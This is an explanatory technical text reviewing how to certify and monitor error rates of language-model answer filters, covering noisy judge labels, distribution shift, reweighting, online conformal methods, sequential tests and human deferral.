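Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to account for the labelling problem in the guarantee, in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They count an answer as right if it entails the reference answer, whereas the previous section asked whether a source entails the answer.

Asked who plays Draco Malfoy, Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, answered that the actor is Tom Felton. The reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies." Exact match marks the model's answer wrong, although a person marks it correct.

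The definition also has gaps, because an answer that adds a false detail can still entail the reference. An answer vaguer than the reference should fail, but labellers may pass it. In one of the paper's examples, the reference gives 25 December 2008 as the release date of a film about Benjamin Button, and Alpaca's answer gives only 2008. The paper marks the answer as correct, although "2008" does not entail a particular day. The bound covers the labels people gave, whether or not those labels followed the definition.

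Labelling entailment by hand is slow, so the method also uses questions that have a reference answer but no human label for the model's answer. An entailment model labels these answers instead. It passes an answer if the estimated probability that the answer contradicts the reference is low enough, so an answer that neither entails nor contradicts the reference can pass.

### From the judge's error rate to the true one

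The entailment model here acts as a judge, and it can make two kinds of mistake. The true error rate among accepted answers is

wrong answers the judge passes − right answers the judge fails + all answers the judge fails

with each term as a share of accepted answers. The last two terms together give the wrong answers that the judge fails, and the first adds the wrong answers that it passes. With shares of 4%, 1% and 3%, the true error rate is 4 − 1 + 3 = 6%. For 1,000 accepted answers, the counts are:

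| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 930 | 10 | 940 |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The judge's labels give an error rate of 3%, half the true rate of 6%. With 30 recorded errors in 1,000 answers, the binomial upper limit is about 4.1% at 95% confidence, so a team that trusted the judge would certify that the system meets a 5% target. Another 100,000 labels from the same judge would only bring the limit closer to 3%.

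Lee, Kim and colleagues bound each term separately for a given cutoff on the verification score:

1. On accepted answers with human labels, make the judge strict enough that an upper limit on the share of wrong answers it passes is at most a chosen level.
2. On the same answers, compute a lower limit on the share of right answers the judge fails.
3. On accepted answers without human labels, compute an upper limit on the share the judge fails.
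4. Add the first and third limits and subtract the second.

The method then averages this result with an ordinary binomial limit from the human labels, weighting each according to how many answers it covers.

Bounding three quantities separately loosens the overall bound. Suppose people have labelled 500 accepted answers and the judge has graded 10,000 others, with the same shares as in the table. At 95% confidence overall, with the 5% chance of failure split equally among the three limits, the upper limit on the error rate is about 9.5%. The 500 human labels alone would give about 8.1%, so adding the 10,000 automatic labels makes the bound worse in this example.

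The proof also has two weaknesses. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof, it treats the cutoffs visited by a binary search as if they were fixed in advance. It uses the same human labels both to adjust the judge and to count the correct answers the judge marks wrong. Neither problem caused a visible failure in the experiments, where error rates stayed well below the target.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and Alpaca

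The researchers labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They used four-fifths of these for calibration and the rest for testing. Selective Generation used three-quarters of the calibration labels, plus 10,000 answers without human labels. The target error rate was 25%, with δ = 0.02.

The results in the table use agreement among repeated answers as the verification score, except for Selective Generation, which selected this score, the model's own probability, or a combination of the two. The error rates come from human labels on the test answers.

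| Labels used to set the cutoff | Met the 25% bound in calibration? | GPT-3.5: wrong among accepted | Accepted | Alpaca: wrong among accepted | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no | 9.1% | 53% | 5.5% | 26% |
| Human and unchecked automatic labels | yes, but without a guarantee | 18.4% | 79% | 7.0% | 32% |
| The same, with uncertain automatic labels removed | yes, but without a guarantee | 20.0% | 82% | 7.3% | 34% |
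| Selective Generation | yes | 15.9% | 73% | 6.9% | 32% |
| All human calibration labels, no automatic ones | yes | 22.1% | 86% | 9.8% | 41% |

With exact-match labels, certification failed at a 25% error target for a system that was wrong on only 9% of the answers it accepted. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, with the model's own probability as the score, certification failed on all 100 random splits using exact-match labels and succeeded on all 100 using human entailment labels.

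The case for the automatic labels is weaker. Lee, Kim and colleagues compare Selective Generation's 73% acceptance rate with 75% for human labels alone, and conclude that the method does nearly as well with fewer labels. But the 75% averages the results from a good score and a poor one. With the good score, the acceptance rate for human labels alone was 86%, and even unchecked automatic labels did slightly better than Selective Generation. With the poor score, the acceptance rate for unchecked automatic labels was only 42% on GPT-3.5's answers. Selective Generation's practical advantage was that it selected a good score automatically.

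Both models are now far behind current ones, and a 25% error target would be too high for most products. The method tried to set a cutoff with noisy labels and correct an imperfect judge at the same time. Later work has dealt with these two problems separately.

### Random and systematic label errors

Random label errors usually make the bound on the error rate too high. Suppose 2% of accepted answers are wrong and 5% of labels are flipped at random. The recorded error rate is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%, so the system appears to miss a 5% target that it actually meets.

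In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) studied how wrong labels affect methods that select a batch of cases, as Conformal Alignment does. When they replaced between 5% and 15% of the calibration labels at random, the method they tested stayed within its error target but selected far fewer cases. In another simulation, the labels were numbers and a case was good if its number was high enough. Noise that tended to raise the numbers pushed the error rate among selected cases well above the target. To account for wrong labels, they correct the estimated number of false selections within each predicted class, but the resulting guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

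An earlier paper, *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), showed how to recover the cutoff that clean labels would have given, using only noisy labels and a known noise level. Its proof assumes that label errors do not depend on the input once the true label is known. This is unlikely to hold for labels from language-model judges, because they are more likely to accept a plausible wrong answer than an absurd one.

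For a self-check, the most harmful label errors are those that correlate with high verification scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) proves that label errors bias a score's measured AUROC if they correlate with the score, whereas random errors only add noise. In a human check of 450 answers, part of the correlation came from length, which affected both some of the scores and some of the automatic graders. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the answering model would create a similar correlation by passing self-consistent errors, which score high on agreement. A judge's accuracy on all answers may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on accepted ones.

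### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A team can estimate the judge's net error directly instead of bounding each kind of mistake. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse this correction, known as *prediction-powered inference*. For a cutoff fixed in advance, it works like this:

1. Have the judge grade a large number of accepted answers. Suppose it fails 300 of 10,000, or 3%.
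2. Draw a separate random sample of accepted answers, say 500, and have both people and the judge grade them.
3. Subtract the judge's error rate on this sample from the human one. If the judge passes 20 wrong answers and fails 5 right ones, the difference is (20 − 5)/500, or 3 percentage points.
4. Add the difference to the judge's rate on the large set. The corrected estimate is 3% + 3% = 6%.

This is the same identity as before, with the first two terms estimated together. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as both sets are random samples of the same accepted answers. The judge's quality only affects the uncertainty, which has a variance of

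p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m

where p is the share of answers the judge fails, n is the number it grades alone, d is the share on which it disagrees with people, g is the difference between the true error rate and the judge's, and m is the number of human labels. In the example, the standard error is 1.01 percentage points, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 7.7% by the normal approximation. The 500 human labels alone would have a standard error of 1.06 points. The judge's 10,000 grades are worth about 58 extra human labels.

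The gain is small because the judge disagrees with people on 5% of the answers, nearly as often as the answers are wrong. A weighted version of the correction relies less on a poor judge. The next table gives the number of human labels needed for a standard error of one percentage point. It assumes that 5% of accepted answers are wrong, that the judge has graded 10,000 other answers, that its two kinds of mistake are equally common, and that the weight is the best possible. Reaching the same standard error without the judge would take 475 human labels.

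| Judge and people disagree on | Human labels, plain correction | Human labels, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of accepted answers | 105 | 98 |
| 3% | 315 | 258 |
| 5% | 525 | 372 |
| 7% | 735 | 444 |

At a 7% disagreement rate, roughly that in *ListQA* and *AMA-Bench*, the plain correction needs more human labels than using no judge, while the weighted correction saves about 30 labels. Judges may do better on accepted answers, which tend to be easier, but checking this requires human labels.

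Another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use human labels to estimate how often the judge marks right answers as right and wrong answers as wrong, then solve for the true error rate. Their formula implies that when 5% of answers are wrong, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds has to be right about 96% of the time to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, met that standard, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark to beat human labels alone.

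To certify an error rate, a team must turn these estimates into a test. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the target for the true error rate into a target for the judge's failure rate, then subtract a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a judge fails 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. A 5% target for the true error rate then becomes a target of 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75% for the judge's failure rate. With 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the margin at 95% confidence lowers that to about 7%, which corresponds to a true error rate of 2.7%. The exact binomial test on the 500 human labels alone is easier to pass, since it allows 16 errors, or 3.2%. Feng and colleagues also find that their test beats human labels alone only if the judge is good enough.

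To choose among several cutoffs, a team can use the method in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024), which is fixed-sequence testing with upper limits computed from the plain correction. Bad automatic labels make the limits looser but not invalid.

The human-labeled sample has to come from the system under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case study in which Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models. The judge's score was the share of right answers it accepted plus the share of wrong answers it rejected, minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a random one 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the correction estimated for one model to the other can reverse which of the two appears more accurate.

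A judge can also abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses human labels to set a cutoff on the judge's uncertainty, so that at most a chosen share of the verdicts it gives are wrong. If the judge marks 3% of the accepted answers it grades as wrong, and at most 2% of its verdicts on them are mistaken, then at most 5% of the answers it grades are wrong. People still have to grade the answers on which the judge abstains.

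### When people make mistakes too

All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If reviewers miss one in five wrong answers and never mark a right answer wrong, a valid 5% bound on the errors they record allows a true error rate of up to 6.25%. *AMA-Bench* had at least two people label each answer and brought in a third when they disagreed, which removes many careless mistakes but not those that the reviewers share.

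*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge calibrated on imperfect human labels is measured against the annotators' judgments instead of the truth. It gives a correction that requires the annotators' error rates, but establishing those rates takes better labels. The correction also assumes that, among correct answers and among wrong ones, the judge's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. That assumption fails when convincing wrong answers fool both.

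## Does the bound survive when questions, sources or models change?

Even with perfect labels, a calibration set represents only cases like those it contains. If the questions, sources or model change afterwards, the error rate among accepted answers can rise above the target while the cutoff and its certificate stay the same.

### Where the proofs assume that nothing changes

Applying an exact binomial limit to next month's answers assumes that they come from the same source as the calibration set, and the calculation does not test whether they do.

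Conformal proofs pool the new case with the calibration cases and assume it is equally likely to be any member of the pool. If users start asking harder questions, the new case is more likely to be among the worst in the pool, and the chance of an error can exceed α.

Many ordinary changes break the assumption:

| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| New topics | Questions that were rare or absent in calibration become common |
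| A different retriever | The model gets different source texts, so the same question can have a different answer, score and chance of error |
| A model update | Both the answers and the scores change, so a score of 0.9 may be more or less reliable than before |
| A changed prompt | The same as for a model update, even though the model is the same |
| Hostile users | People look for questions whose wrong answers score high, and choose new ones according to how the system replied |

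New topics may change only the mix of cases, if the system is as accurate on each topic as before. A new retriever, model or prompt can change how often an answer with a given score is wrong. Hostile users also make the cases depend on one another, and the binomial calculation is valid only for independent cases.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing a prompt. They set a cutoff with a 10% error target for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions from school tests. They then reworded the prompt in formal language or asked the model to reason in steps.

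| Prompt in use | Prompt used to set the cutoff | Questions answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 87% | 7.3% |
| Formal wording | Original | 90% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning steps | Original | 67% | 20.3% |
| Reasoning steps | Reasoning steps | 36% | 6.7% |

The formal wording made little difference, but the request for reasoning nearly tripled the error rate. The system also answered fewer questions, so a team watching only the acceptance rate might have concluded that the system had become more careful. A new cutoff brought the error rate back below 10%, but the system then withheld almost two-thirds of the answers.

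### How much harm can a new mix of questions do?

If only the mix changes, there is a simple limit on the damage. Divide the accepted cases into kinds, such as topics. Let sₖ be the share of kind k among accepted cases at calibration, tₖ its share now, and eₖ its error rate, which stays the same. The old error rate is the sum of sₖeₖ, and the new one is the sum of tₖeₖ. If no kind has become more than B times as common, so that tₖ ≤ B × sₖ for every k, then

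new error rate ≤ B × old error rate

An error rate of 5% can therefore become at most 5B%.

In the earlier example, 300 of the 400 accepted answers were about general knowledge, and 5 of those were wrong. The other 100 were about tax law, and 15 of those were wrong. If tax law grows from a quarter of the accepted answers to half, B is 2 and the limit is 10%. The actual error rate would be 8.3%, halfway between 1.7% for general knowledge and 15% for tax law.

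If a team needs an error rate of at most 5% and expects B to reach 2, it can certify a limit of 2.5% instead. At 95% confidence with a single cutoff, the smallest error-free sample that suffices then rises from 59 accepted answers to 119.

B has to be measured on accepted cases because it can be larger there than among incoming queries. Suppose no kind of query more than doubles its share of incoming queries, but the acceptance rate falls from 60% to 30%. A kind's share of accepted answers can then quadruple, because its accepted answers may double while the total halves. If a kind of query was absent from calibration, no finite B covers it. The bound also fails if a new prompt or model changes the error rates within kinds.

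Salem and colleagues tested a modest shift toward harder questions. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the hard share to half, making hard questions 1.5 times as common. Qwen's average error rate rose by a factor of 1.4, from 7.0% to 9.9%. That average was still just below the 10% target, but the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of the random trials.

Even without the shift, the error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of trials, although the method was meant to fail in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. A likelier explanation is that their rule tests 100 cutoffs without correcting for multiple comparisons and picks the loosest one that passes, and that chance variation in the test half of the data pushes some measured error rates above 10%.

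Multiplying by B can also be far too pessimistic. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group becomes 21 times as common while everything else becomes about 1% less common. That means the group grows from roughly 0.05% of cases to 1%. Multiplying a 5% error rate by 21 gives a limit of 105%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. But even if every case in the group were wrong, the overall error rate would rise by only about one percentage point. In general, the rise can't exceed the total share gained by the kinds of case that became more common. A team can therefore calculate both limits and use the lower one.

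### Calibrating on another model's answers

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which deletes low-scoring claims from an answer, when the calibration answers come from a different model. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model source texts to answer from. Small open models wrote biographies from Wikipedia pages, solved competition mathematics problems using background notes, and answered real search queries from reference passages.

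The researchers calibrated the cutoff separately on two sets of 50 examples. One set came from Mohri and Hashimoto's work and had claims written by GPT-4 and labelled by people. The other came from the model under test. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was largest in mathematics.

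Some scores based on entailment models held up when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but using them meant deleting many more true claims. When Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers, their advantage disappeared.

People labelled the GPT-4 claims, whereas gpt-5-nano labelled factuality in the rest of the study, so a difference in labelling may account for part of the fall. Fifty examples are also very few. Even with no shift, the true failure rate of a cutoff set on 50 examples with a 10% target has a standard deviation of about four percentage points across calibration sets.

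In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues left the calibration set unchanged and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones from gpt-5-nano. They kept a false claim only if the model judged that it could have made the mistake itself, and otherwise generated another.

The share of answers without a false claim dropped sharply as the proportion of inserted claims rose. In mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%. One reason is that a single surviving false claim is enough to exclude an answer from this share. If each inserted claim has a 5% chance of passing the cutoff, independently of the others, an answer with five of them has a 23% chance of keeping at least one.

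A team that expects such errors can put them in the calibration set too. Chen and colleagues replaced 25% of claims in the test answers and varied the share of replaced claims in the calibration set. Results were still far below the target when that share was 10%, and reached the target at 25%. At 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary.

The repair used a stricter cutoff, which left many more answers with no claims. The method counts these empty answers as true, so some of the recovery came from answers that contained no information for the user. A team also has to guess the proportion of errors in advance, and if the guess is too low, the method misses its target.

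Chen and colleagues also looked for scorers that need less computation. On the biographies, a small entailment model called DeBERTa matched or beat scores from language models, and they report that it reduced computation more than a hundredfold. But by their own estimates, DeBERTa needs about 1/29 as much computation as gpt-oss-20b and 1/67 as much as Qwen3-8B, the scorers they compared directly. Only their estimate for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, 1/306, supports the hundredfold figure. On mathematics, the language-model scorer kept more true claims. A scorer that needs less computation makes it easier to rescore everything after a change, but getting new labels takes as much work as before.

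### Why some transferred cutoffs still work

The cutoffs in Bedi, Lin and colleagues' *CARE* (2026), a medical summarisation system, mostly still worked on new data, which seems to show the opposite. CARE marks summary sentences that the source may not support and points out important source sentences that the summary may have left out, but it doesn't withhold summaries. It uses Learn then Test to bound the average share of a document's true omissions that it misses, with a target of 15% at 95% confidence.

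Bedi and colleagues set cutoffs on each of five collections and applied them unchanged to the other four. The average share of missed omissions was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and 15.5% in the other.

| Cutoffs set on | Omissions missed on the same collection | Omissions missed on the worst other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Hospital stays | 10.3% | 7.9% |
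| Chest X-ray reports | 2.1% | 11.1% |
| Discharge records | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.4% | 11.6% |

The cutoffs met the target because their miss rates started well below it. Those calibrated on X-ray reports missed omissions five times as often on biomedical articles as on X-ray reports, but the resulting miss rate of 11.1% was still below the 15% target. If the rate had started at 10%, the same increase would have taken it far past the target. Learn then Test leaves some margin to allow for an unlucky calibration sample, but its theorem does not cover data from another collection. Bedi and colleagues make the same point and recommend recalibrating for each new setting.

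The system achieved that margin by flagging many source sentences for review, between 62% and 72% of them on three of the five collections.

CARE's check for unsupported sentences uses conformal risk control, which bounds only an average. The target was to leave an unsupported sentence unmarked in at most 15% of documents. On the discharge records, the rate was 12.7% with a random split, but 17.5% when the researchers calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones, which have more sentences that can be wrong.

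### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, a team can keep its old labels and weight each case by its *likelihood ratio*, the frequency of that input in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the calibration data. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this weighting for conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).

In the tax example, each general-knowledge answer gets a weight of 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 and each tax answer a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2. The weighted number of errors is 5 × 0.67 + 15 × 2 = 33.3. Dividing by the total weight of 400 gives the new error rate of 8.3% without any new labels.

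This is an estimate, and the exact binomial test does not apply to weighted counts. One way to get a valid test is to keep each calibration case with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, here B = 2. That keeps every tax answer and about a third of the others, roughly 200 answers in all, but discards half the labels. The exact test applies to the remaining answers because they are a sample from the new mix.

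For conformal sets, the weighted method sorts the calibration scores from best to worst and sets the cutoff at the first score where the cases so far hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new case, which the method treats as having the worst possible score.

*KMM-CP* (2026) explains that weighting works only if the relation between inputs and labels has not changed and the calibration data cover every kind of input that now occurs. Weighting therefore can't correct a cutoff after a model update.

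It also makes the labels less informative. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight. In the tax example, the 400 labels are about as informative as 300 equally weighted ones. If tax law grew to 90% of accepted answers, they would be only about as informative as 123.

Finding the weights is the biggest difficulty with language models, because almost every prompt is new and nobody can count how often it occurs. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, turn each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from prompts in the new setting. If there are equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a calibration prompt an 80% chance of coming from the new setting, that prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 =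 4. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new setting, but no labels for them.

One study tested weighted conformal prediction on 16 open models and 17 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. It calibrated on one subject and tested on another, giving 272 pairs of subjects for each model. The sets of candidate answers were supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well short of 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half of them. Weighting raised the median rate at which the sets included the right answer for every model, and made the sets somewhat larger.

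The improved method can still miss its target. Its theorem lowers the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the score distributions differ between the two settings, and measuring that difference would require labels from the new setting. The experiments also concern sets of answers, so they do not show how well the weights would control errors among accepted answers.

### Adjusting the cutoff as feedback arrives

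Online methods make no assumption about how the data change. They adjust the cutoff after each case instead. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple version in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It replaces the fixed target α with a working target αₜ and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the step. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.9 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.1. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss.

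Adding up the updates over T cases shows that the average miss rate is exactly α + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). The working target can't fall much below zero, because once it reaches zero the set includes every candidate and can't miss. If the working target starts at 10% and γ = 0.01, the average miss rate after 1,000 cases is at most about 1.1 points above the target, whatever users ask. With γ = 0.001, it could be about 10 points above. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that small steps make the method slow to adapt, while large steps make the cutoff swing more.

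The guarantee applies to the average over time, so a system with a 10% target can miss 20% of the time one month if it never misses the next. A rule that ignored the questions would also meet that target if it offered every candidate nine times out of ten and none the tenth time. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds that much of the other theory from 2021 needs further assumptions, which are hard to justify when a team should be using recent data to update its model and scores.

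The update also requires knowing the right answer after every case, but a chatbot's users can rate only the answers they see, so nobody learns whether a withheld answer was right.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method for this situation. For each question, the method draws a cutoff at random from 1,000 candidates, favouring those that have done well so far. If it releases an answer that scores 0.8, the user's rating also shows how every cutoff up to 0.8 would have done, since all of them would have released the same answer. When it abstains, it gets no information about looser cutoffs. Because the draws are random, it occasionally uses a looser cutoff and releases some doubtful answers, and the ratings show whether they were right.

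The theorem limits the long-run error rate among accepted answers, even if hostile users choose their questions after seeing the system's earlier decisions. It allows the error rate to exceed the target by a margin that shrinks slowly as the number of questions grows. With 60,000 questions and 95% confidence, that margin is about 5 percentage points if the system answers everything and about 10 points if it answers half.

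The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with a 10% target on streams of 60,000 questions, drawn at random from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions.

| Share from Natural Questions | Wrong among all accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8% |

Another language model rated every released answer. In a separate check, it agreed with people on about 92% of about 4,300 answers. Real users rate only some of the answers they see, and annoyed users may be more likely to respond, so a method that learns from their ratings could settle on the wrong cutoff.

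### An average can hide a bad group

When a fifth of the questions came from Natural Questions, the overall error rate was 7.0%, below the 10% target. But across all the streams and both models that Lee and colleagues tested, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions. If someone had asked only the harder kind of question, at least 16% of the answers they received would have been wrong, even though the system met its target overall.

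The obvious remedy is a separate bound for each group. These bounds don't depend on how common each group is, so they also protect against changes in the mix of groups, as long as the error rates within groups stay the same. In Salem and colleagues' test with more hard questions, separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the share of trials with an error rate above the target from 47% to zero for Qwen3-4B. For Gemma-3-4B, whose scores ranked answers less well, the share fell only from 15% to 11%.

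Each group needs enough labels of its own. For five groups, a 5% target error rate and 95% confidence that all the bounds hold at once, each group needs at least 90 labeled accepted answers, with no errors among them, or 450 in all. With 50 groups, the minimum is 135 per group, or 6,750 in all.

Salem and colleagues try to ease this problem by arranging groups in a hierarchy, for example all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within a subject. The system first applies the cutoff for the most specific group that has one. If the answer doesn't pass, it applies the cutoff for the next broader group. The method calibrates each broader cutoff only on the cases that reach it, which are harder than average.

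The hierarchy kept the overall error rate at or below 10% in all 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48% for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When the researchers tightened a single cutoff until it answered as many questions as the hierarchy, it protected the worst-off group about equally well. The hierarchy's advantage is that it finds a safe level by itself, whereas the single cutoff had to be set using the hierarchy's acceptance rate.

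The formal guarantee is also weaker than the paper presents it. The proof, like COIN's, does not account for the uncorrected search for a cutoff within each group. The version used in the experiments also reuses the same labels at every level, which requires an extra allowance. Salem and colleagues estimate that this allowance is usually below one percentage point, but at worst it reached 34 points, on the small set of science questions.

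No choice of groups can extend the protection to every possible question. Vovk (2012) and Barber and colleagues (2021) proved this for prediction sets. When inputs almost never repeat, a method that must reach its target for each input separately, under any data distribution, has to produce sets too large to be useful. For numerical predictions, the sets must typically be infinitely wide.

The same reasoning applies to self-checks. Suppose a question almost certainly isn't in the calibration set, and the system's answer to it could be right or wrong. The calibration data and the score would be the same either way, so the system would be equally likely to release the answer. A guarantee for every question must hold when the answer is wrong, so the system would have to withhold the answer almost every time, right or wrong. This applies to every other rare question too.

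Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee that covers every possible group above a certain size, but it is hardly easier to achieve. If the miss rate has to be at most 10% in every group that makes up a tenth of the cases, a method can do little better than aim for 1% overall, because all the misses might fall in the same tenth. A team can still get useful bounds for a short list of groups it names in advance, such as languages or subject areas, if it can recognise the group from the query.

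### Monitoring and recalibration

A team that plans to replace its model, prompt or retriever can run the new version on labelled questions and set a new cutoff before release. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a harder benchmark to the school science questions, the system answered 29% of them using the old benchmark's cutoff, and weighting the old labels raised this to 38%. With labels from the new questions alone, it answered none after 25 labels, 56% after 100 and 70% after 500. Twenty-five labels were too few because a 10% target at 95% confidence requires at least 29 accepted answers, even if all are right.

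For changes that nobody planned, a team has to keep labelling a random sample of the answers it releases. Repeating an ordinary test every day would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. A *sequential test* avoids this by keeping a running total that the team can check as often as it likes. For a 5% limit, one such test works like this:

1. Start with a total of 1.
2. For each labelled answer, multiply the total by 2 if the answer is wrong and by 0.947 if it is right.
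3. Raise an alarm if the total ever reaches 20.

If the error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the total does not grow on average. At a lower error rate, it shrinks on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality implies that the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues.

If the error rate jumps to 10% just as monitoring starts, the alarm takes around 150 labels on average. At 15%, it takes fewer than 60. At 7%, this version of the test may never raise an alarm, and detecting such a small excess would require a smaller multiplier for wrong answers. After a long quiet period, the total may also be close to zero, which delays the alarm, so teams restart the test from time to time and allow for the extra false alarms.

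The test detects a problem only after some harm has been done. If the team labels one released answer in a hundred, it will have released 15,000 answers by the time it has 150 labels, and about 1,500 of those answers will be wrong at a 10% error rate. The test also needs correct, prompt labels, which are hard to get when an answer about a contract or a diagnosis can take months to prove wrong.

Changes in the scores or the acceptance rate are an easier warning to check for, because they need no labels. The prompt that asked for reasoning steps cut Qwen's acceptance rate from 87% to 67%, which a team would have noticed within a day. But the scores can stay the same while the answers get worse, for example when a source goes out of date and the model keeps repeating it with the same confidence.

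After an alarm, the team can withhold all answers or go back to an earlier version while it collects new labels. Labels on released answers are enough to test the current cutoff or a stricter one. To loosen the cutoff safely, the team also needs labels on a random sample of the answers it withheld.

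## What is guaranteed once rejected cases go to people?

A certified cutoff limits errors among the answers a system releases on its own. When the system abstains, a person may answer instead, and the certificate doesn't cover that person's mistakes. Users receive both kinds of answer, so the certificate doesn't bound the error rate of the whole service.

### The error rate of the whole system

If every query ends in either an accepted answer or a human one, then

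system error rate = acceptance rate × accepted-answer error rate + deferral rate × human error rate on deferred cases

Suppose a system accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and defers the other 300 to people. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, that makes 35 errors. If people get 10% of the deferred cases wrong, they add 30 errors, and the overall error rate is 6.5%. If they get 25% wrong, they add 75, and the overall rate is 11%, even though the cutoff and its certificate are the same.

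The overall error rate is a weighted average of the AI's error rate on accepted cases and the human error rate on deferred cases, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. If a team has bounded the AI's rate at 5% and the human rate at 10%, the overall rate is at most 10%, however many cases go to people.

Referring rejected cases to people reduces errors only if the people are wrong less often than the answers they replace. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, the system with a cutoff of 0.90 referred about 12% of questions for review. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, the same models got 31% of those questions wrong, so reviewers would have to get fewer than 31% wrong for referral to improve on that prompt.

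Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply the formula to AI agents that audit patient records, for example to check whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They ran 16 agents on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose a cutoff on each agent's stated confidence, and the other half to test, at 95% confidence, whether the agent and its reviewers together would be right at least 76% of the time.

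| Agent | Right with no review (first half) | Cases sent to reviewers | Right among accepted (calculated) | Lowest reviewer accuracy that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 72% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 75% | fails at any accuracy |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence is better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones, so it needs less review. GLM-5.2 sends so few cases to reviewers that it would fail the test even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

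No clinician reviewed any cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases they received, which means that no cutoff could raise the whole system's accuracy above 90%. The last column of the table is more useful than this assumption because a hospital can compare it with its own staff's performance.

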